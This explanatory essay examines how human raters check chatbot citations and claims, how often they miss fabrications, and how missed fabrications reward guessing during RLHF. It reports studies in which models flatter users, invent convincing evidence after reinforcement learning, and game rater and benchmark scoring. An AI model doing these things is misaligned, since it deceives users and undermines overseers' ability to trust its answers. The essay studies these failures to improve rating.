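Google's LaMDA supported its answers with a web address. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, object that a bare address leaves the checking to the user. Their system, GopherCite, gives a short answer with one quotation, which the software forces to match the source word for word. Raters then decide whether the answer is plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and whether the quotation supports it.

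A quotation supports an answer only if it convinces the rater that the whole answer is true. The answer fails if the rater needs any other information or knows that the answer is false. When asked for the most famous building in Rennes, GopherCite named the cathedral and quoted a passage describing it as a Roman Catholic church and a historic monument since 1906. The answer was plausible but unsupported, because the passage didn't mention fame.

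*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that writes a search query, receives fragments of web pages from Google and then composes its reply. The interface can show those fragments as evidence, so a rater can see the text the model was given. GopherCite also receives retrieved pages before it replies, but it writes its answer first and then picks a quotation to go with it.

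These systems save the rater a search. They also prevent quotations from invented pages, because software copies the quotations from real ones. But an answer with a real quotation can still be false. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and raters found 59.3% of its answers both plausible and supported. Other raters, who saw the answers without the quotations but with lists of correct and incorrect answers, rated only 22.4% as truthful.

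A true answer to that question is harder to support, because few pages state that the drink doesn't give people wings. Other true claims have the same problem, such as Menick and colleagues' example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which no short quotation can establish. A rater who insists on a quotation may therefore favour a false claim with a convenient source over a true claim without one.

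The quotation can also be accurate but selective. A model might cite a study without mentioning that several later ones failed to reproduce its result. GopherCite's raters would probably not have noticed, because they had to judge from what was on the screen, which included the page's title but not its address. Nakano and colleagues admit that their procedure encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly. Both teams suggest having a second model look for evidence against the claim. Without one, a rater could open the page and read the text around the quotation, though this uses up some of the time saved.

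### A full set of instructions for references

TREC's *Guidelines for Evaluating the Answers and References Generated by LLMs* combine many of these ideas. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, runs shared tests of search systems. In one of its 2024 tasks, models answered clinical questions and cited abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers. The rater first decides whether the answer as a whole addresses the question. If it does, the rater checks whether each sentence would be clear to a healthcare professional and identifies its assertions, excluding definitions of medical terms and remarks the model makes about itself.

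The rater then compares each assertion with each reference for that sentence, selects the relevant sentences in the abstract and chooses a label:

- **Supports:** at least one sentence in the abstract agrees with the assertion.
- **Contradicts:** at least one sentence disagrees with it.
- **Neutral:** the abstract is on the right topic but neither confirms nor refutes the assertion.
- **Not relevant:** the abstract has nothing to do with the sentence.

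A rater therefore makes six judgements for a sentence with two assertions and three references, one for each pairing. This is slow, but it shows when a reference supports only half of a sentence. Raters use the "neutral" label for a real paper that is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim, a problem they would miss if they only glanced at the title.

Raters separately judge whether the answer needed each assertion, labeling it required, unnecessary, borderline or inappropriate. For example, a well-supported claim about the causes of a disease is unnecessary when the question was about treatments. TREC reserves "inappropriate" for content that might harm a patient, including unverified claims such as that ivermectin treats COVID-19.

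A rater who splits an answer into assertions should keep any words that limit when, where or for whom a claim holds. One of TREC's examples drops such words. In the sample answer, pain after a hip replacement falls as patients move more "in the first week", but the sample assertion leaves out those four words. TREC's example of a contradiction is a sentence about pain rising *after* the first week. That sentence contradicts the shortened assertion but not the original sentence.

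The definitions also overlap, because an abstract can contain one sentence that agrees with a claim and another that disagrees. Raters read only abstracts, so they may judge a claim neutral when the detail that supports it appears only in the full text.

### Following a citation to its source

TREC's raters have the abstracts, so they never need to check whether a reference exists. A chatbot working from memory may give only the text of a citation. Suppose an answer about binge eating cites "Marsh and Okafor (2021), 'Meal Timing and Relapse in Binge Eating Disorder'", in volume 14 of a real journal, pages 211–224, with a DOI. This reference and the results below are made up for the example.

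| Check | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the DOI work? | It leads to a paper on kidney stones | The DOI is wrong, but the article may exist |
| Does the exact title exist? | Two catalogues have no match | The article may be invented, or they may not list it |
| Do the authors fit? | An Okafor publishes on eating disorders, but never with a Marsh | The model may have attached a real researcher's name |
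| Do the volume and pages fit? | Another article fills pages 205–219 of volume 14 | The reference is wrong as written |
| Does the text support the claim? | There is no text to read | The claim has no support from this reference |

Checking the DOI is quickest, but a rater shouldn't rely on it alone. In the test of its psychiatric references, GPT-4o gave the wrong DOI for many real papers. A working DOI can also belong to a different paper, so the rater has to compare the title on the page with the title in the answer.

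A title search works best when the rater tries the exact title in quotation marks, then a few distinctive words from it in case the chatbot changed the wording. The result has to be the work itself, or an entry for it from a publisher or library. A mention in another paper's reference list is not enough, because the same invented title may have been copied there.

Even if the title exists, other details in the reference may be wrong. In the 26-model test, about half of the references with a real title and a working identifier had a wrong author list. The rater should check every name against the paper, then read enough of it to see whether it supports the claim.

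Some instructions prevent raters from checking links. For one comparison with answers from Reddit, Nakano and colleagues removed WebGPT's references and asked new raters to use a search engine for any claim that wasn't obvious. The researchers warned raters that answers might contain fabricated information, but also told them not to click any links. Raters who obeyed could not have discovered that a link in an answer was dead or led to an unrelated page.

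### Why a failed search isn't proof

A rater can confirm that a source exists by finding one genuine record of it, but a failed search may only mean that the rater looked in the wrong place. In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (January 2026), Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference and discovery services at Michigan State University's libraries, says she can't definitively prove that an article doesn't exist, but she can explain where a real article would appear and report that it isn't there. Before ChatGPT, she could be fairly sure that a reference someone sent her existed somewhere, even if it was hard to get.

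How much a failed search shows depends on how good the search is. Let $p$ be the share of references that are invented and $c$ the chance that a search finds a real one. If the search never mistakes an invented reference for a real one, then

$$P(\text{invented} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}.$$

Suppose 20% of references are invented, which is about the rate for GPT-4o in the psychiatric test. If a search finds 95% of real papers, a reference it can't find is 83% likely to be invented. If the search finds only 60%, as it might for old books or local reports, that likelihood drops to 38%, so the reference is probably real. If a second search that also finds 95% of real papers fails too, the likelihood rises from 83% to 99%, but only if the papers it misses are unrelated to those the first misses. A second catalogue that leaves out the same small journals as the first adds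 much less.

Marcyk's approach works because it limits the search. A rater can't look through everything ever published, but can read the contents page of volume 14. If another article fills the cited pages, the reference is wrong, although the same authors might have published the paper elsewhere. A useful note for the developer would record the results of both the volume check and the title search, for example "not in volume 14, no match for the title in two catalogues".

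### Sources that are hard to reach

A publisher's page usually shows the title, authors and abstract of a paywalled article, which is enough to confirm that the article exists but often not that it supports a claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded 802 of the 8,000 fact-checking articles they started with because they were behind paywalls or no longer online. They also saved a copy of each page of evidence in the Internet Archive in case the original disappeared. People who build a dataset can discard articles they can't read, but if a developer discarded every answer that cites a paywalled paper, the reward model would get no training on such references.

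A library catalogue can confirm a printed book's title and edition, but someone has to find a copy to check the cited page. A chatbot may also translate a German title into English, so a search for the exact words finds nothing even though the book is real. Searching for the author and the original title may help, but the rater must still read German to judge whether the book supports the claim.

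Some catalogues take weeks or months to add new papers, so the journal's own site is a better place to look for very recent ones. A rater who checks an answer long after the model gave it can also be misled, because the facts may have changed since. Schlichtkrull and colleagues limited searches to pages published before each claim. For the comparison with Reddit answers, Nakano's raters accepted anything that had been accurate within the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all valid answers to a question about the current president. This rule avoids penalising an answer for its age, but it also lets outdated information pass.

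Claims about private people are even harder to check. The 183 people in the FActScore test all had Wikipedia pages, but a dentist in a small town may have almost no public record, so a failed search is little evidence that a claim is false. A search may also turn up someone else with the same name. Some of FActScore's raters disagreed because one had Carlos Alfonso in mind and the other Carlos J. Alfonso. Searching further may also invade a private person's privacy, so it is often best to stop at "cannot verify".

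### What checking costs

Min and colleagues paid raters $15 to $25 an hour, and each biography cost about $4 to check. If all of that went on wages, it paid for 10 to 16 minutes of work. The biographies contained an average of 34 facts across the three systems, so each fact cost about 12 cents and would have taken 17 to 28 seconds to check. Raters could work this quickly because they usually needed to consult only one website.

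A comparison of two answers with 30 claims each involves 60 claims. The table shows the estimated cost of checking them under three procedures, at the same wages. The WebGPT estimate uses the reported average of about 10 minutes per comparison, whatever the number of claims. The open-search estimate uses an assumed three minutes per claim.

| Procedure | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| References supplied, as in WebGPT | 10 minutes | $2.50 to $4.20 |
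| One known source, as in FActScore | 17 to 28 minutes | About $7 |
| Open search for every claim | 3 hours | $45 to $75 |

Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons, which would take roughly 3,600 hours at 10 minutes each. At three hours each, they would take 64,500 hours and cost about $1 million to $1.6 million in wages. Having several raters judge each pair, as the AIS and GopherCite studies did, would multiply the hours and wages by the number of raters.

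Few budgets allow this, so raters have to choose what to check. It makes sense to check names, dates, exact figures and references before common knowledge. If 10 of the 60 claims contain such details, checking them at three minutes each takes half an hour and costs $7.50 to $12.50. Min and colleagues found that claims were less often supported when they were about less famous people or came later in a biography. The systems they tested date from 2023, but a rater with time for only a few searches could reasonably start near the end of the answer.

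How a developer pays raters also affects whether they search. Nakano and colleagues paid by the hour, so a rater who spent 20 minutes on a difficult pair lost no pay. Someone paid a fixed amount for each comparison would earn half as much per hour by taking 20 minutes instead of 10.

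## How often do raters miss fabrications, and why?

Raters can miss most of the factual errors in chatbot answers, even when instructed to look facts up. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) come close to measuring this directly in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. Their raters marked 4.3% of ordinary answers as factually wrong, but the researchers checked a sample themselves and found errors in 20.3%.

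Most studies of raters count factual errors of every kind, so they give no separate figure for invented names and sources. An invented reference could be easier to catch than other errors, because one search may expose it. It could also be harder, because raters can find articles debunking a popular myth but not a thesis that a chatbot has just made up.

### Raters who could use Google

Hosking and colleagues had five models write 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some of the texts sound assertive and others cautious. Raters saw two texts at a time and answered yes-or-no questions about each, including whether it was factually incorrect. The researchers told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then checked 300 of the texts themselves.

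| Tone of the text | Marked wrong by raters | Marked wrong by researchers | Most the raters can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |

The figures leave out texts in which the model refused to answer. The last column divides the raters' rate by the researchers' rate. It is an upper limit because it assumes that every text the raters marked contained an error.

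The researchers' sample was small, with only about 60 texts for each of five styles, since other hidden instructions asked for simple or technical language. A rate of 20.3% means about 12 texts with errors, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 32%. Even at 12%, the raters would have caught only a little over a third of the errors. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased.

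The raters' figures come from combined verdicts. About four people judged each text, and Hosking and colleagues took the most common verdict, or the average of the tied verdicts if there was a tie. A single rater's correct objection would therefore not have counted.

Tone affected the raters more than the facts did. They marked cautious texts as wrong more often than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in them. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims. Assertive texts had about as many errors as ordinary ones, allowing for the small samples, but raters marked them as wrong half as often. Technical language had no such effect, though the researchers had expected long words to make a text seem more credible.

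### An error can be marked and still count for little

A rater who gives only an overall preference doesn't have to look for errors. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of raters mark ten types of error in 900 texts, while another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. The experiment collected 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

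Raters agreed much more about refusals (0.94) than about factual errors (0.64), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Raters can recognize a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" just by reading it, but they have to check a date to find out whether it is false.

The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's text lowered it much less. The raters who gave the scores may have noticed the factual errors and not minded them, or they may not have noticed them at all. We can't tell which from this experiment, because other people marked the errors. But raters in the later experiment missed many errors even when they were asked about facts, so raters who weren't asked probably missed at least as many.

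Whatever the reason, a chatbot that answers "I don't know" would probably do badly with raters like these.

Hosking and colleagues also included answers that the same model had written to a different prompt. Raters scored these off-topic answers lower than the answers they were paired with over 97% of the time, so nearly everyone was paying attention. But they also marked the off-topic answers as factually wrong more often, even though being off-topic doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall impression first and let it influence their judgement of each type of error. If so, raters may accept a fluent, relevant answer as accurate without checking it.

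Assertive texts benefit from this. In the later experiment, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. The correlation doesn't establish which influences the other, since better answers may sound more confident.

### Dead links and irrelevant citations

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected preferences for an early chatbot. Raters talked with the model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. They often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, even though a dead address is about the easiest fabrication to expose, because checking it takes one click.

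Bai and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and a reply with a dead link may still have been the better of the two. The evidence is still useful because the raters were told to value honesty and could have caught the error in seconds. This suggests that telling raters to reward honest answers does little unless they are also expected to check which answers are honest.

Today's chatbots often search the web, so more of their links lead to real pages. Checking whether a page supports the claim is harder. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to such links. On their public website, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots with web search and votes for one. They collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025.

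Visitors tended to prefer answers with more citations. In the researchers' statistical model, an answer one unit ahead in citations, on a standardized scale, would win about 55% of the time if the two answers were otherwise equal. A one-unit lead in length gave about 58%. Longer answers have room for more citations, so the two effects may overlap.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to read the cited pages and classify each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly the same estimated effect on votes (0.29 and 0.27), while contradicting citations had no clear effect. An irrelevant citation could be a page on a related subject or one that says something slightly different from the claim, and either would look reasonable to somebody who read only the title.

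Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A model that finds many pages may also write better answers for other reasons, and visitors may have voted for it because of those. The visitors were volunteers asking their own questions, not paid raters instructed to check answers. Three experts reviewed 100 of the votes and, excluding ties, agreed with the visitor 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, since only the visitor knew what they wanted from the answer.

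### Raters who couldn't look anything up

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested raters who had no access to the internet or other fact-checking tools. Sycophancy here means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistake. For each of 266 common misconceptions, such as "the spiciest part of a chili pepper is the seeds", raters compared a reply that persuasively agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. Five raters judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 judgements.

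Raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. A misconception counted as harder if Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, assigned it a higher probability of being true, so the harder ones were not necessarily harder for people.

This design measures how well people can tell truth from falsehood by reading alone, as raters do when they don't bother to search or when they judge a field where searching wouldn't help. It doesn't measure how often raters miss fabrications when they do look things up.

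Other differences from ordinary rating made the raters' task harder in some ways and easier in others. The false replies were unusually persuasive, because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each and used a preference model to choose the best. But raters always had a well-argued correction next to the false reply. In an ordinary comparison, the other answer is unlikely to mention that a cited thesis doesn't exist. Raters may also have met some of these myths before, which can't happen with a newly invented source.

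Sharma and colleagues call the collection a proof of concept and admit that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. They recommend a larger, more thoroughly verified set.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that raters missed a larger share of errors after the models went through reinforcement learning. This makes raters' mistakes harder to manage than if the share had stayed constant.

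In the main test, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In a second test, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it. Both groups judged answers from the model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which.

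| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's own accuracy hardly changed. The general preferences came from Chatbot Arena, the voting site that also hosts Search Arena. For programming, Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgements to train on, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. These tests resembled the checks their students tended to write.

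In the first row of the table, the raters' overall error rate, across both right and wrong answers, rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Three minutes was too short to do the job properly, since a passage of 5,000 tokens has close to 4,000 words and would take around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Laziness doesn't seem to explain the raters' mistakes. Raters used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. A correct judgement on a reading question also paid $3, compared with $1.50 for an incorrect one.

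Some of the wrong answers relied on invented evidence. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the earlier version's was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer, while the later version's was more convincing. The later version defended one wrong answer about open-access journals with fabricated statistics, and a rater commented that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The rater could have searched the passage for those statistics, but would have needed to suspect them first.

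The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the tests covered only reading comprehension and programming. Wen and colleagues expect the result to extend to other subjects because raters have the same weaknesses there, but they didn't test this. A rater with three minutes might also do better at checking a reference than at skimming a long passage.

### Time and pay

Hosking and colleagues paid raters £0.60 for each pair of texts they checked for errors. Raters typically earned more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than 2 minutes and 50 seconds on a pair. In that time they had to read a prompt, which could be a whole news article, read two responses, and answer at least seven questions about each. This left very little time to check claims on Google.

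The fixed fee gave raters little reason to work more slowly. The study's quality controls tested whether raters had read the material, so raters could pass every check without opening a search engine, even though the instructions asked them to use one.

Bai and colleagues used two pay schemes. Raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who supplied about 80% of the data, earned a fixed amount per task. Those on the freelance site Upwork could easily be paid by the hour. The researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork but got data much faster from Mechanical Turk. They don't report whether either group caught more errors.

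Anthropic's researchers chose raters by the quality of their writing, expecting that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would have better judgement. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, so a few raters who never click on links could affect a large part of the training set. The researchers later agreed with the raters' choices only about 63% of the time, which is poor by the standards of similar projects, though the figure covers preferences of all kinds and not only facts.

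### Confidence, unfamiliar subjects and forced answers

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data to find which qualities raters reward. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 qualities, such as friendliness and truthfulness, then estimated how each difference affected the rater's choice.

Raters were more likely to choose truthful answers. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of their choice, and an authoritative tone was the best predictor in some versions of the analysis. No single quality changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The "truthful" labels came from GPT-4, so a fabrication that GPT-4 missed would have counted as true.

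A confident tone is a much poorer guide to knowledge in a chatbot than in a person. People who know a subject usually sound surer of it, so it is reasonable to give their tone some weight. But a model can be told to sound authoritative, as Hosking's models were, without learning anything new.

Raters rely more on such cues when they don't know the subject. A specialist in eating disorders might wonder why they have never heard of a supposedly important trial, but to anyone else its title just sounds plausible. Raters missed most of the errors in Hosking's texts even though these were about ordinary products and household tasks, so there is little reason to expect people without medical or legal training to do better with references in those fields.

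A rater who can't tell whether a claim is true may still have to choose an answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many responses in preference data reflect no real opinion. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people will answer questions they have no view on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When a survey offers "I don't know", the distribution of answers can change dramatically.

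If the same is true of facts, some recorded preferences for an invented source are close to guesses. Adding a "cannot verify" option to the form should expose some of these guesses, but the survey findings concern opinions, so the effect on fact-checking could be larger or smaller.

Ghafouri and colleagues support their argument with two sets of ratings about values and harm. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much unreliable raters can matter, but it doesn't measure how often raters get facts wrong. The consistency test they propose also has limited use for fabrications. A rater who gives opposite verdicts on the same answer a week apart is probably guessing, but one who trusts every confidently stated reference will pass the test and miss the same fabrications each time.

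### Do experts, training and more time help?

Hosking's and Wen's studies suggest that careful readers with enough time do much better, although neither study compared the same raters under different conditions. The researchers in Hosking's study found errors that their raters had missed, and the correct answers in Wen's reading test came from three to five people who had no time limit.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) compared experts with ordinary online workers on a closed-domain task. Raters decided whether a text was consistent with a source text. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

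| Raters | Examples | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers, three per example | 400 | 0.07 |
| Two experts, working separately | 222 | 0.49 |
| The same experts after discussion | 222 | 0.85 |

The experts were two of the paper's authors. They judged only cases where a language model had disagreed with the existing label, so their examples were harder than average. On disputed cases alone, the online workers' kappa was just below zero, so the experts' advantage is probably larger than it appears in the table.

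Raters who agree no more than chance would predict can't all be accurate. Even strong agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two people can make the same mistake, and discussion can persuade a hesitant expert to accept a colleague's wrong view. For this study, Nahum and colleagues chose workers with minimal qualifications and no special training to represent the lower end of crowd work, and they point out that trained workers may be more reliable.

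Workers who had judged more examples did better. Practice may have improved their judgment, or better workers may just have stayed longer. If practice explains the difference, a developer could train all its raters, but otherwise it would have to test people and keep the best.

Training and incentives only help so much when raters are short of time. Wen's raters did practice examples, passed a skills check and earned more for correct judgments, but still accepted 41% to 70% of wrong answers to reading questions. Paying by the hour or setting a minimum time per comparison addresses the shortage of time more directly.

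Raters also reject claims that are supported. Nahum and colleagues found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of examples from four published datasets. In one example, the source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the claim "She is the nominee in 2016" had been labeled inconsistent with it. Telling raters to be more suspicious could therefore help them catch more fabrications but also lead them to reject more supported claims.

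A developer who combines several verdicts faces the same trade-off. One alternative to a majority vote, which Nahum and colleagues also used, treats a text as faulty if any one of three raters objects. Suppose each rater independently catches 30% of fabrications and wrongly objects to 10% of sound answers. A majority vote catches 22% of the fabrications and rejects 3% of the sound answers, while the single-objection rule catches 66% and rejects 27%. The single-objection rule is better suited to selecting answers for an expert to review than to giving a final verdict.

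### A separate question about facts

A cheaper change is to ask raters about errors before asking which answer they prefer. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had first marked errors and from people who hadn't. For almost every type of error, the first group's scores were more closely tied to the errors.

The separate question makes noticed errors count for more, but it doesn't make raters notice them. The raters in the table at the start had a separate question about facts and could use Google, yet they caught at most about a fifth of the errors in ordinary texts. Asking for a link to the evidence might work better than asking for a yes or no, because raters would have to search to answer. That would take longer, so their pay would have to rise.

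A developer can measure how often its own raters miss fabrications by planting some in the answers they check. Hosking used off-topic answers to test raters' attention, and answers with known fabrications could test their checking in the same way. If raters missed the fabrications in 70% of 200 planted answers, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. The developer could then repeat the test after changing the pay, the time limit or the form, using new fabrications each time so that raters don't learn to recognize the old ones.

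## What do missed fabrications teach the model?

When a rater prefers an invented thesis title to "I don't know", the training data record only that preference. If raters miss enough inventions, the reward model scores invented titles above admissions of ignorance, and the chatbot learns to invent. How strongly it learns this depends on how often raters catch fabrications and how they score answers that decline to guess. Even a rater who catches every error can teach the same habit by scoring "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

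### From a label to a habit

The rule by which a reward model such as InstructGPT's turns two scores into a probability is called the Bradley–Terry formula. If $y_1$ is an invented title, $y_2$ is "I don't know" and $r$ is the score, then

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

As a made-up example, suppose raters catch the invention in 30 of 100 comparisons of this kind. The other 70 labels favour the title. Each label pushes the gap between the two scores toward the answer it favours, with a force equal to the probability the reward model gave to the opposite result. At first the scores are equal and every label pushes with a force of 0.5, so the 70 outweigh the 30. As the title's lead grows, the labels in its favour push less and the others push more. They balance when the reward model predicts that the title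 will win 70% of the time, because 70 × 0.3 equals 30 × 0.7. The title's score is then about 0.85 higher.

The 30 correct labels have narrowed the lead but not reversed it. They also lower the scores of titles that raters missed, because the reward model can't look anything up. It gives all the titles much the same score unless the 30 that raters caught differ from the rest in some way it can detect.

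The chatbot's training then exaggerates the difference. Mohsin and colleagues give a formula for the behaviour that a reward produces, in which the probability of an answer grows exponentially with its reward. Their version leaves out the penalty for straying from the earlier model. With that penalty, the best policy for the chatbot is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

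where $\pi_0$ is the earlier model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the earlier model gave a title half the time and abstained the other half, a $\beta$ of 1 would raise the share of titles to 70%, which matches the raters. A $\beta$ of 0.5 would raise it to 84%, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 to 99.98%. Raters who were fooled in 70% of cases can therefore produce a chatbot that almost never says "I don't know" to such a question.

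Later rounds of training can repeat the mistake. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can keep collecting comparisons of the current best model's answers, then train a new reward model and a new chatbot. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models trained only on example answers, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. In later rounds, raters judge answers from a model shaped by their earlier labels, so the inventions they see are increasingly the kind they missed before.

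### When guessing pays

A simple calculation shows how many fabrications raters have to catch before abstaining becomes the better strategy. Suppose a chatbot can give a specific answer that is right with probability $p = 0.2$. If the answer is wrong, a rater catches it with probability $c$. An answer that passes scores 1, a caught fabrication scores −1 and an abstention scores 0.3. All of these values are illustrative. The average score for guessing is

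$$0.2 + 0.8\big[(1-c) - c\big] = 1 - 1.6c.$$

Guessing is the better strategy as long as its average score is above 0.3, which holds until raters catch about 44% of fabrications. If raters catch none, a chatbot that is wrong four times out of five gets full marks.

The threshold depends on how often the model's guess is right. Raters have to catch 70% of wrong answers before abstaining scores better than guessing if the guess is right half the time, and 35% if it is never right. The threshold also depends on how raters score "I don't know". Lowering that score from 0.3 to 0 raises the threshold for the original guess from 44% to 62.5%. At −0.6 or below, abstaining never scores better than that guess, even if raters catch every wrong answer.

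Hosking's raters caught at most 21% of the errors in ordinary texts and at most 9% in assertive ones. At those rates, guessing would score at least 0.66 in an ordinary tone and at least 0.86 in an assertive one, so the ratings would favor guessing, especially in an assertive tone.

The catch rate can also change during training. In one of Wen's reading tests, raters caught 59% of wrong answers before reinforcement learning and 35% afterwards. If those rates applied here, the better strategy would change from abstaining to guessing, even though the instructions and scores stayed the same.

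The calculation uses the same catch rate for all fabrications, but convincing ones are harder to catch. Suppose raters catch 80% of clumsy references, such as an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe", but only 10% of convincing ones. With the same scores, a clumsy reference averages −0.28, an abstention 0.3 and a convincing reference 0.84. Raters who catch most of the clumsy references may think they are discouraging fabrication, but the chatbot can score higher by making its fabrications convincing than by abstaining.

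### Right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues make a parallel argument about benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining.

They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, including the difficult question sets GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench. The exception is WildBench, where another language model marks conversations from 1 to 10. Even under its marking scheme, "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" answer with some hallucination. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these graders can accept a wrong answer that sounds right.

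The researchers compare two hypothetical models. The first expresses uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, while the second is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. The second scores higher on tests that grade answers only as right or wrong. Adding a few tests for hallucination would make little difference, since the first model would still score lower on all the others. Giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because guessing still improves the score when a search finds nothing.

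Unlike a reward, a benchmark score doesn't directly change a model. The argument depends on developers choosing models and training methods that do well on benchmarks. That seems likely, but a developer could accept a lower score to get a model that abstains.

The effect is easier to see when the grade is itself the reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. One version used a binary reward, which gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other used the ternary reward they propose, which gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

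The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answers that score above the average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. Suppose one answer in a group of two is wrong and the other is "I don't know". Under the binary reward both get −1, so both equal the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Under the ternary reward they get −1 and 0, so abstaining becomes more likely.

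The binary reward scores abstentions the same as wrong answers, so they fall below the group's average whenever the group includes a right answer and never rise above it. Under the ternary reward, an abstention scores above average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. This favors abstaining on questions the model usually gets wrong and answering those it usually gets right.

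The table shows average results on four sets of questions, answered without retrieved documents. The last column is 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers. R-Tuning is an older method that uses examples to teach models to abstain.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
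| Llama, ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |

As Kalai and colleagues would predict, Llama stopped abstaining under the binary reward. Its right answers rose by 4.6 percentage points, which an accuracy score would show as an improvement, but its wrong answers rose by 10.2 points.

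Binary rewards can sometimes reduce the number of wrong answers. When Llama had retrieved documents to use, its wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 47.7% under the binary reward, because Llama answered many more questions correctly. They fell much further, to 18.8%, under the ternary reward. The abstract's main result, a drop in hallucination from 43.5% to 19.4%, is for Llama with documents on one of the four sets.

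Wei and colleagues rank methods by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the average of the ternary reward. Unsurprisingly, a model trained on this reward does well by this measure, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact weights. Without documents, the binary version of Llama gave 5.7 percentage points more right answers than the ternary version and 42.8 points more wrong ones. A user would prefer the binary version only if they thought a wrong answer did less than about a seventh as much harm as a right answer did good.

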